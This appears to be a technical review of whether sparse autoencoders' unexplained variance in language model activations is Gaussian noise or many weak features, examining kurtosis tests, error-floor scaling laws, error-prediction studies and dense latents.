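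Human labelling may have a similar bias. Six of the eight components without a usable label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, compared with four of the 142 labelled ones. Liu and Han point out that patterns that depend on distant text are harder to recognise in the top examples than local patterns. The unlabelled components might be meaningless mixtures, or they might be contextual features that the annotators couldn't identify.

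### Could the high kurtosis be due to chance?

Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million positions from Pile-10k and computed kurtosis over a million positions from the same dataset. They don't mention a held-out set, so some of the kurtosis could come from chance patterns. A direction that points at a single activation gains d²/N in kurtosis. With a million activations, that gain is 0.6 for GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) and 5.3 for Gemma 2 2B (2,304 dimensions).

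Most of the listed components are well above these levels. In GPT-2 Small, 49 of the 50 have an excess kurtosis of at least 3. In Gemma, seven of the 50 fall below 5.3, so kurtosis alone can't show that those seven are real. Four of them do have high-confidence labels, though.

The d²/N estimate assumes an activation of typical length after whitening. One three times as long would add 81 times as much to the kurtosis, or about 48 in GPT-2 Small. Activations can still differ in length after whitening even if they are scaled to the same length beforehand, because whitening stretches some directions far more than others. A few unusual tokens could therefore produce a very high kurtosis. This could explain one Qwen component that has an excess kurtosis of 184 and the low-confidence label "Memorized string in code snippet".

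Measuring kurtosis on new documents would show whether the components reflect chance patterns in the original sample. Liu and Han did test the labels on new text, which is partial evidence that they don't, since chance patterns would rarely pass such a test. For each of the 127 high-confidence labels, a second expert wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that should not. The "after" component scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 on the same sentence with "when" in place of "after". (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.) The expert judged 121 labels supported and six partially supported.

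The audit covered only components that had converged, which may have made the results look better. In GPT-2 Small, every component converged in eight of the 12 layers, and at least 95% did in two more. For layers that failed even this looser test, the number of components was halved until the fit succeeded. A Gaussian tail could cause such failures, because all rotations within it fit equally well. Outliers could also cause them, and were clearly part of the problem, since dividing each activation vector by its length raised the number of fully converged layers from two to eight.

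Even a successful fit returns at most d components, far fewer than the latents in a typical sparse autoencoder, and the reduced fits return fewer still. In standard FastICA, fitting fewer components also discards the directions of smallest variance before the search starts, and some weak features may lie mostly in those directions.

A comparison with an untrained network would also help. Such a network still gives each word its own random vector, so a direction for "after" could have a high kurtosis before any training. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Liu and Han tested labels more strictly, using human experts and controlled prompts, but a correct label for a word detector doesn't show that the model learned the feature.

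### Directions that the model itself uses

A model's weights provide another set of directions to test. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compares two linear approximations to what a layer adds to the residual stream: the best linear prediction of the layer's output from its input, and the layer's average local slope. By Stein's lemma, the two are equal if the input is Gaussian. Their cosine similarity was only 0.44 on real activations, compared with 0.98 on synthetic Gaussian-like inputs with the same mean and covariance. Real activations therefore differ enough from a Gaussian to change how the layer behaves, even if the difference isn't visible along random directions.

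*Sliding Networks* (2026) found a similar contrast inside a small transformer, this time across the coordinates of single vectors. The residual stream had an excess kurtosis of −0.12 after the first block, while the inputs to the neurons within that block had one of about 55. Both were near zero before training, so the model had learned weights that give a few neurons much larger inputs than the rest. However, this could happen without sparse features if the same few neurons receive large inputs at every token. The effect was concentrated in the first block, and the median excess kurtosis of neuron inputs across all blocks was only 0.5.

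Neither result separates strong features from weak ones, so a handful of strong features could produce all of the non-Gaussianity even if the rest of the activation is Gaussian.

### Sparse and nearly Gaussian descriptions

*Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) follows only the mean and covariance of the activations from layer to layer. It reports that this captures the qualitative behaviour of early and intermediate layers in trained encoders, which are transformers that read a whole text at once. The theory leaves out layer normalisation and replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with linear ones, because otherwise a Gaussian input would not stay Gaussian. The mean and covariance can be useful for describing how layers behave, but by the rotation argument they can't determine the feature directions.

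*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) explains why activations in real transformers may stay non-Gaussian. If a layer replaced its input with a dense mixture of the old coordinates, each new coordinate would sum many old ones, which would shrink its excess kurtosis. But transformers add each layer's output to its input, so non-Gaussian parts of the input survive and can accumulate. This analysis is about coordinates, and a rotation can make every coordinate look Gaussian while leaving a sparse feature just as sparse along its new direction.

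A third approach combines the two descriptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models activations during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a fixed direction and g is Gaussian noise spread evenly over many other directions. If there are 1,000 of these directions, the noise along each has a standard deviation of only about 0.03b. A threshold that lets v₁ through can then remove nearly all of the noise, even if the noise is as large in total as the v₁ term. An autoencoder would keep the stable direction and lose the varied part. This closely resembles the hypothesis about weak features, but the Gaussian part is an assumption of a simplified model and not something that the paper found in activations.

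The measurements support the part of this picture that concerns strong features, since activations are clearly far from Gaussian along some directions. But the kurtosis of whole activations is a poor test of whether the rest is a sum of many weak features. Suppose the SAE residual supplies 20% of the variance along some direction, is independent of the reconstruction, and has an excess kurtosis of 5, which is far from Gaussian. It would add only 0.2² × 5 = 0.2 to the excess kurtosis of the whole activation, while a Gaussian residual would add nothing. A single strong feature could easily hide that difference.

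## How much do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

If activations contain a large, nearly Gaussian tail, it should be easiest to see in what remains after an autoencoder removes the strong features. With 32 or 64 active latents, autoencoders typically leave 10% to 40% of the variance unexplained. These figures exclude one dominant direction, which can make the error look much smaller if it is included. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but so slowly that some of it looks permanent.

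### Missing features and missing variance

Olah's July 2024 note for Anthropic estimates dark matter by the number of missing features rather than by unexplained variance. An autoencoder that Anthropic trained on its model Claude had found 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets intersect. Olah guesses that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. This suggests that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the autoencoder had found, with the missing ones correspondingly rarer. Olah adds that there may also be features for memorised passages, and that features below some firing rate may be effectively impossible to find without much more efficient methods.

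The estimate assumes that each piece of knowledge has its own feature. A model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and the words in the shop's name. Far fewer features would then be missing.

Even if the estimate is right, we can't infer from it how much variance the missing features supply. Suppose a dictionary contains the 13 million most common features out of 1.3 billion, and that all the features are the same size. If the firing rate of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i, the missing features supply 21% of the variance. They supply 2% if the rate is proportional to i^(−1.2), and 0.02% if it is proportional to i^(−1.5).

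A larger dictionary can split one feature into several latents, so counting latents doesn't reliably show how many features a network has. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this problem on small networks trained on three parity puzzles of four bits each, which limits how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew from half the size of the hidden layer to 16 times its size, the feature count levelled off if the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing even though there were no more meaningful features to find.

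### A scaling law with a floor

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how the unexplained variance depends on dictionary size. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network, after scaling every activation to the same length. For a dictionary with n latents, of which k are active at each token, they fitted the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) with the formula

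L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary size n grows. At k = 32 it is about 1.49·n^(−0.163). The second term doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor, which at k = 32 is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.47) = exp(−1.61), or about 0.20.

| Latents n | Part that shrinks with n | Floor | Total FVU | Floor's share of the total |
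|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 39% |
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 47% |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 56% |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 80% |

The last two rows are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents, but they lacked the computing power to train it to convergence and left it out of the series. Each doubling of k, the number of active latents, lowers the floor by only about 6%, so it is still 0.18 at k = 128. The formula applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

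The missing part affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from the 16-million-latent autoencoder, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder looked almost perfect, at 98.2%, on a more common score that compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero.

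Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the reconstruction error to have a floor. Scaling laws for language models include one because text is partly unpredictable, but an autoencoder receives the same vector it has to reproduce. A large enough dictionary could reconstruct any activation with a single latent by having a latent for every direction. Even so, the formula fitted substantially better with a constant term representing a floor.

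They suggest that activations are made of components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured could be "completely unstructured gaussian noise". This appears to be the source of the Gaussian-noise explanation of autoencoder error. They don't propose that the noise is a sum of weak features, but their hypothesis is compatible with this, since such a sum can be practically indistinguishable from Gaussian noise.

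### Why dictionaries improve so slowly on Gaussian noise

To see how noise would behave, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with k = 32 on 768-dimensional Gaussian data. The loss fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with roughly n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 Small activations, which are also 768-dimensional. Halving the loss takes about 14 times as many latents at the GPT-2 rate and 34 million times as many at the Gaussian rate.

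The case of a single active latent shows why the slope is so shallow. A vector's cosines with random directions in d dimensions are roughly Gaussian with variance 1/d, so the largest of n cosines is about √(2 ln n / d). The best direction therefore captures a fraction

2 ln(n) / d

of the vector's squared length. With d = 768 and n = 16,384, this comes to 2.5%, slightly above the true figure of about 2% given earlier. Doubling the dictionary adds only 2 ln 2 / 768, or 0.18% of the variance. The new latents help only by making it a little more likely that one of them happens to point in roughly the right direction. Capturing half of the variance with one latent would take more than 10^115 of them.

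A similar estimate for 32 active latents comes close to the measured slope. Let S be the sum of the 32 largest squared cosines. The chosen directions all lean slightly towards the vector. When we add them, the parts that point towards the vector reinforce each other, while the remaining parts are unrelated and add up like random noise. With the best overall scaling, the fraction left unexplained is about 1/(1 + S). For a random dictionary, S is about 0.42 with 16,384 latents and 0.75 with a million, so the unexplained fraction falls from 0.70 to 0.57, giving an exponent of about −0.05.

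By this estimate, an autoencoder can explain 30–40% of the variance of pure noise without finding any real features. If it used all its active latents on strong features instead, almost all of the noise would remain unexplained.

The experiment shows how Gaussian noise would scale if activations contained it, but not whether they do. A nearly Gaussian sum of weak features should scale the same way as long as the autoencoder can't identify the feature directions, so we can't tell from the slope whether the remainder is meaningless noise or many weak features.

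Gao and colleagues also measured how much latents vary in firing rate and importance. They define a latent's importance as its average squared value, which approximates how much the squared error would rise without it. The logarithm of the firing rate followed a bell curve, but the logarithm of importance looked more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Taken literally, this means importance follows a power law at both ends, with a few very important latents and no clear lower limit.

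Typical importance also fell as dictionaries grew. This would happen if larger dictionaries reach weaker features, but also if the extra latents only split features that the smaller dictionary already had. In both cases, the average firing rate of a TopK latent is k/n by construction, and a limited amount of variance is divided among more latents. The measurement also covers only learned latents, so the distribution among missing features could be quite different.

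### An error hidden by one direction

An autoencoder can report a tiny unexplained fraction while missing much of the activation. In the middle layers of many models, a few tokens have extremely large values in a few coordinates. These *massive activations* can put nearly all of the variance along one direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

total FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions).

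Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance. If that direction has a fraction w of the total variance, the other directions share only 1 − w, so an autoencoder can miss much of their variance and still leave little of the total unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives an extreme example in Qwen 2.5 7B, where one direction has 99.89% of the variance. Autoencoders for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance in the other directions.

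The table gives results for six of the nine models in that comparison. Each autoencoder had four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, with 64 latents active.

| Model | Variance in the largest direction | Total FVU | FVU in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
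| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% |

These dictionaries are small, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and were trained on only five million different tokens. Larger dictionaries trained on more text should have lower error. The error tends to be higher for larger models, and Gao and colleagues likewise found that autoencoders for larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

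The FVU outside the dominant direction is probably not much larger than Gao and colleagues' floor of 0.20, because they first scaled all activations to the same length. For one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the FVU outside that direction is 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units, but 1.03 times the total FVU after scaling. Among public dictionaries for other models, the median of this ratio is 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 for Qwen Scope. Removing the longest activations, under 1% of them, lowers Qwen Scope's ratio to about 1.03.

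Much of the error in Qwen came from how the autoencoders were trained. At the roughly 2% of tokens with massive activations, a standard autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the dominant one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Unexplained variance in the other directions fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, so about a third of the error was not due to a Gaussian tail. In the other eight models, the same change reduced the error by only 1–5% in relative terms, so most of their unexplained variance has some other cause.

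The same paper varied the dictionary size for GPT-2 Small. With 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents, the FVU outside the dominant direction was 17.6%, 14.9% and 13.1%. A power law plus a constant floor of about 9.5% fits these three points exactly. But about a fifth of the latents in the largest dictionary fired too rarely to count as alive, compared with almost none in the smallest. If we plot the error against the number of living latents instead, the exponent is −0.27 for the first step and −0.25 for the second, so there is little sign of a floor. Dead latents can flatten a curve in the same way as noise.

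### The floor at different layers

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at only one layer of GPT-4. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, extended the analysis to all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public autoencoders from Gemma Scope. They measured error relative to each activation's squared length and left out the tokens with the most extreme errors.

Most layers have autoencoders of only two sizes, too few to distinguish a floor from a slowly falling curve, so Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at just six layers. In each model, activations at the layers with higher floors also varied locally in more independent ways (a higher *intrinsic dimension*) and lay on a more curved surface.

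The estimated rate of improvement at these layers depends heavily on whether the formula includes an error floor. With 50 active latents, the exponents for the three layers of the 2B model are between −0.12 and −0.23 without a floor, and between −0.38 and −0.40 with one. The dictionaries could therefore be improving slowly towards zero error or quickly towards a limit.

Curvature, rather than Gaussian noise, may explain some of the error that sparse autoencoders leave. If activations lie on a curved surface, a few active latents can only combine into points on a flat piece of space, and the surface bends away from it. To test this, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space and trained autoencoders with up to 4,096 latents on each. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly but left an error on curved ones.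 Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error at the largest dictionary size, and intrinsic dimension alone for 23%. An autoencoder can therefore leave a persistent error even when the data contain neither noise nor many weak features.

The Gemma results are less clear because the larger dictionaries had too little training. Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries with up to 16,000 latents, 8 billion for those with 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion for those with a million. According to Gao and colleagues, the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. If 4 billion tokens were enough for 16,000 latents, 524,000 latents would need about 38 billion and a million would need about 60 billion, so both sizes would have received about a quarter of the training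 they needed. Undertraining raises a dictionary's error, which flattens the right-hand end of the curve and raises the fitted floor.

The choice of data points may also have favoured finding a floor. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues removed points where the error rose with dictionary size and points where the improvement accelerated, since neither can happen under their formula. Removing accelerating points makes a curve more likely to look like it is levelling off. They kept 91% of the points.

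### Is the floor real?

An ideal autoencoder has no error floor, because a dictionary with a latent for every direction would leave no error. Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature leaves a floor even with infinitely many latents, but as latents become denser, each has to cover a smaller and therefore flatter piece of the surface. They acknowledge that the fits can't show whether the floor would persist in real models at infinite size. We can still ask whether the error stops falling at any size that researchers could train, or keeps falling too slowly for them to notice.

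An invented example shows how hard this is to tell. Suppose the true loss is

2·n^(−0.25) + 0.3·n^(−0.04),

which eventually falls to zero. If we fit a power law plus a constant to its values at 10,000, 100,000 and a million latents, we get a floor of 0.127 that doesn't exist.

| Latents | True loss | Fit with a floor of 0.127 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4076 | 0.4076 |
| 32,000 | 0.3482 | 0.3484 |
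| 100,000 | 0.3018 | 0.3018 |
| 316,000 | 0.2651 | 0.2649 |
| 1 million | 0.2359 | 0.2359 |
| 10 million | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| 1 billion | 0.142 | 0.153 |

The two curves differ by at most 0.1% between 10,000 and a million latents. This is less than the variation between autoencoders that differ only in their random seed. For the GPT-2 Small dictionaries in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.2% of the error.

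The slow term in this example has the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise, but undiscovered features can produce the same term. In the equal-size model of Michaud and colleagues, the unexplained variance falls as n^(−α) when firing rates are proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so features with firing rates proportional to i^(−1.04) would give an exponent of −0.04. Those features could all be strong and easy to recognise when they fire, and the dictionary would miss them only because it has too few latents.

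Michaud and colleagues describe another possible cause of a shallow slope. Some features may take a continuous range of values, such as the time of day represented as a position on a circle. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error by dividing the circle among more latents, each covering a shorter arc. If the error on such a feature falls as n^(−β), with β smaller than α, adding latents to the circle eventually reduces the error more than learning new features does. The total error then falls only as n^(−β). In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

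It is unknown whether this happens in real models. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial features that also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping and the problem didn't arise.

Zaher and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a true floor with a slow decline. They tested the constant floor against three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws like the one in the example, and the constant was the best choice by AIC at five of the six layers. But AIC penalises each additional parameter, so the constant gets the better score when the second power law is so shallow that both formulas fit equally well. The result shows that a floor describes these dictionaries well, but it doesn't rule out a slow decline.

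Larger dictionaries could separate the two curves, but training them would take far more compute. In the example, the curves differ by only 1% at 10 million latents and by 8% at a billion. If the n^0.65 rule held that far, training a billion latents to convergence would take about 90 times as many tokens as training a million. Stopping early to save compute would flatten the curve and could make it look as if there were a floor.

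## Is the unexplained part made of undiscovered weak features?

Undiscovered features almost certainly make up some of the SAE residual, since larger dictionaries keep reducing it. It is still unclear whether the rest is a nearly Gaussian sum of weak features. The most detailed study of the residual rules out the simplest version of this idea, that the whole residual is the sum of very many similar, independent weak features. But its results could still be explained by weak features that are more active in some contexts than in others.

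### Dividing the error into three parts

Engels and colleagues studied public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens unusually well. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the other 97,000.

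The equation Engels and colleagues use for the residual has three terms: unlearned features, a dense part and introduced errors. Nobody can observe these terms separately, so the team estimated them from two measurements. The first is how the FVU falls as dictionaries grow. The second is how much of the residual a linear function of the activation can predict. They call the linearly predictable part *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*.

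In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error at about the same fraction of the activation's variance. Engels and colleagues therefore counted the unlearned features as part of the linear error and suggested that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the autoencoder. The dense part would be the linear error that remains no matter how large the dictionary gets.

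Their results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B give a rough idea of the sizes. Shi and colleagues list the fitted curve as FVU = 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. With 16,384 latents the FVU is about 0.31, and the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal for this dictionary. The three terms would then be:

- unlearned features: 0.125
- errors that the autoencoder introduces: 0.155
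- the dense part: 0.03

By this estimate, a Gaussian tail that no dictionary learns could account for only about a tenth of the error. But the estimate assumes that the nonlinear error contains little of the dense part, which would not hold for Gaussian noise.

### Predicting the error vector

The linear regressions predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, averaged over its coordinates. They predicted more of it for smaller dictionaries and for dictionaries with fewer active latents. Engels and colleagues checked whether the regression was only correcting reconstruction vectors that were too short. If it were, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.5.

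Predictability of this kind doesn't show that the error contains features, because any additive part of an activation is partly predictable from the whole. Write x = r + e, where r is the reconstruction and e is the residual. If the decoder is the best least-squares fit for its latents, e and r are uncorrelated. Now take the reading along one direction, scale it to variance 1, and let f be the residual's share of that variance. The covariance between e and x is then f, so the best linear prediction of e from this reading is f·x. It accounts for a fraction

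f² / f = f

of the variance of e. The predictable share of the error along a direction is thus the share of variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained there, provided readings along the other directions add no information. This calculation uses only variances and covariances, so Gaussian noise, weak features and strong features all give the same answer.

An autoencoder that left 31% of the variance unexplained in every direction would have an error that is 31% predictable. The error of the 16,384-latent dictionary was about 50% predictable, so it reconstructs some directions much worse than others. Engels and colleagues likewise conclude that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. The formula also explains why larger dictionaries have less predictable errors, since they leave less variance unexplained.

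A constant nonlinear error is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't have to come from something that dictionaries can't learn. Along one direction, the nonlinear error is a fraction f(1 − f) of the variance, where f is the fraction that the dictionary leaves unexplained. If larger and larger dictionaries leave 70%, then 50%, then 30% unexplained, the nonlinear error is 21%, 25% and 21% of the variance, so it hardly changes while the residual shrinks by more than half.

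The name "nonlinear error" can also mislead. It is

e − f·x = (1 − f)·e − f·r,

a mixture of the residual and the reconstruction. If e were independent Gaussian noise, some of it would count as linear error and some as nonlinear error. The formula also accounts for another of the paper's results, which is that the reconstruction r predicts half of the variance of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead because the nonlinear error is partly a function of r. The predictable share is again f, so an unexplained share of about one half in the directions that matter would be enough to produce it.

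### Two synthetic tests with different results

Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They took an autoencoder's reconstructions and passed them through the autoencoder again as if they were activations. Each artificial activation was an exact sum of known latents. They deleted some latents from the dictionary to imitate unlearned features, added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and added Gaussian noise to the output to imitate introduced error.

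The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount of output noise. The estimates therefore rise and fall with the right quantities, but their sizes could still be wrong, because an estimate that was always a quarter of the dense part's true size would have a correlation of 1 with it.

The second test used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time and firing rates that followed a power law. Engels and colleagues added no noise and removed some of the directions to imitate an imperfect dictionary. As they removed more directions, the share of variance explained by the reconstruction plus the linear prediction of the error followed a parabola with its lowest point in the middle, although it should have stayed constant.

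They don't find the failure surprising, since other researchers have found that random vectors imitate activations badly. But the formula for nonlinear error predicts a curve of this shape. When the removed and remaining features are spread evenly over the same dimensions, the share explained is 1 − f(1 − f). It equals 1 when f is 0 or 1 and falls to ¾ when f is one half. The nonlinear error in this test consisted entirely of missing features, which overlapped so much with the others that no linear function could separate them.

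The method therefore works if the unlearned features mostly have their own directions. A very large number of weak features would have to share directions with the strong ones, as in the second test, and the method would misclassify many of the weak features as introduced error.

### Predicting the size of the error

The squared length of the error, ‖e‖², is more informative. Engels and colleagues reported that a linear regression on the activation explained 70% to 95% of its variance between tokens. The regression worked less well in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

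If e were Gaussian noise with mean zero and independent of r, this prediction would fail completely. A linear regression can only use the covariance between x and ‖e‖². Because r is independent of e, that covariance is the average of e‖e‖². This average is zero because e and −e are equally likely and their contributions cancel.

Sparse features behave differently because they are skewed. Engels and colleagues prove that the prediction is perfect for independent on/off features at right angles. If feature i has size a_i when active, its reading is either 0 or a_i, so multiplying the reading by a_i gives its square. The sum of these products over all features is linear in the readings and equals ‖e‖². If sizes vary between firings, the prediction is worse but still explains 85% of the variance when the features are rare and their sizes follow the positive half of a Gaussian centred at zero.

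This no longer works when there are many more features than dimensions. For n equal features in random directions, with far fewer than d active at once, ‖e‖² is roughly proportional to the number of active features. A linear probe should therefore give every feature the same weight. But it has only d coefficients with which to set n weights, and the best it can do is to explain about

d / n

of the variance. Gemma 2 9B has d = 3,584, so a tail of a million equal features would make at most 0.4% of the variance in ‖e‖² predictable. To reach 70%, the tail could have no more than about 5,000 features. The observed figures therefore rule out a residual that consists only of a large, uniform tail of independent weak features.

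They don't rule out Gaussian noise whose variance depends on the context, if the context can be inferred from the activation. In thousands of dimensions, the squared length of a Gaussian vector with fixed variance hardly changes from token to token. For d = 3,584, its standard deviation is 2.4% of its mean. If the variance differs between contexts with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, context accounts for almost 99% of the variation in ‖e‖².

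A small number of strong features could have the same effect. Suppose Gaussian noise supplies 90% of the residual's variance and strong on/off features supply the other 10%, with an average of one active per token. The number of active strong features varies much more from token to token than the length of the noise does, so this number accounts for about 95% of the variation in ‖e‖².

| Composition of the residual (d = 3,584) | Largest predictable share of the variation in ‖e‖² |
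|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | 0% |
| A million equal weak features in random directions | 0.4% |
| 90% Gaussian noise, 10% strong features | 95% |
| Gaussian noise whose variance depends on context | 99% |
| Strong on/off features at right angles | 100% |

The last three rows are all compatible with the measurements, although the error is mostly Gaussian noise in two of them. The prediction depends on the part of the error that makes it larger at some tokens than at others, and that part may be small.

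The same study also found that tokens a small dictionary reconstructs badly tend to be reconstructed badly by a larger one, which fits the idea that context matters. This would happen if weak features were more active in some passages, but also if both dictionaries lacked the same strong features.

Engels and colleagues also applied the test to the whole activation and found that its squared length was almost perfectly predictable. They call this reassuring for the idea that activations are sums of features. But a Gaussian vector can also pass the test if its mean isn't zero. If x = μ + δ, where μ is the mean, then ‖x‖² contains the term 2μ·δ, which is linear in x. When the mean accounts for half of the average squared length and the rest is Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, a linear function of x can predict two-thirds of the variation in ‖x‖². This objection applies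 much less to the SAE residual, because the decoder's offset should keep the residual's mean close to zero.

The linear error passed the test more easily than the nonlinear error, and Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. But if f is the same in every direction, the linear error is f·x, and its squared length is exactly as predictable as the activation's, whatever the residual contains.

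### Dictionaries trained on the error

Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each of the two parts of the error from the 16,384-latent dictionary. The one trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The latents for the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test, in which a language model describes each latent and uses the description to predict where the latent fires.

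If features were easy to find in one part and absent from the other, we would expect a larger gap. We also don't know how much of the 41% to 46% explained comes from features, since autoencoders can explain part of the variance of pure noise. The estimate used earlier for 768-dimensional noise suggests that a dictionary with 16,384 latents, 60 of them active, would leave about 87% of evenly spread noise in 3,584 dimensions unexplained. Both new autoencoders left far less unexplained.

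But the residual's variance is almost certainly not spread evenly, and noise in fewer dimensions is easier to reconstruct. By the same estimate, Gaussian noise spread evenly over 630 dimensions would give an FVU of 0.54, and over 780 dimensions it would give 0.59. The linear error should be the more concentrated of the two parts, because it is largest in the directions that the original autoencoder reconstructs worst. A difference in covariance between them could therefore produce the whole five-point gap, even if neither part contained any findable features.

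Extra latents can also lower an autoencoder's loss when the data contain nothing for them to represent. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues, in which the data come from two round Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

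### Features that are only rare

If the missing features are rare but strong, autoencoders should learn them more easily from text that contains them more often. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on layer 20 activations from the two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these autoencoders explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size trained on general text. People could match many of the medical latents to clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The remaining error was smaller and less linearly predictable.

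O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical dictionaries learned linear features that the general ones had missed. The clinical latents support this. The drop in FVU does too, but medical text probably also varies in fewer directions, which would make even Gaussian noise easier to reconstruct. The drop in linear predictability adds little evidence, because it follows from the formula whenever FVU falls.

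Specialised text helps dictionaries find rare features like feature A, but not common, weak ones like feature B. The experiment therefore suggests that some of the features general dictionaries miss are rare, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining error comes from weak features.

### Dense directions with a meaning

Some of the unexplained variance may come from properties that are relevant at nearly every token. A sparse autoencoder has to use one of its few active latents each time it represents such a property, so it may leave out many of these properties. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examines the dense latents that autoencoders do learn (those that fire on more than 10% of tokens).

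They first removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents didn't have this effect. Many dense latents also formed pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, so each pair could represent positive and negative values along one line.

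Both results show that something in the activations makes autoencoders learn dense latents, but Gaussian noise could also have this effect. If the noise varied much more along a few directions than along the others, an autoencoder could efficiently reduce its reconstruction error by learning a pair of opposite latents for each of those directions. Removing the directions from the activations would then make the latents unnecessary.

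Better evidence comes from what the latents track. Sun and colleagues found that some track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or passage. Some respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Only one pair closely matched the direction of largest variance, and few of the others lay mainly in the subspace of the top five directions.

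Some dense latents seem to have a different meaning in each context. In one passage, a pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along these directions and used a language model to identify which side the new text resembled. It usually could when given examples from the same passage. For 11 pairs, it rated 2–5% of cases unclear with those examples and 53–80% with examples from other passages. Someone who collected the strongest activations from many unrelated texts might easily mistake such a direction for noise.

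Dense features might also pass statistical tests for noise. A kurtosis test can miss an on/off feature that is active often enough, and a continuous property might have a Gaussian distribution by itself. Unlike the features in a weak tail, these could be few and strong.

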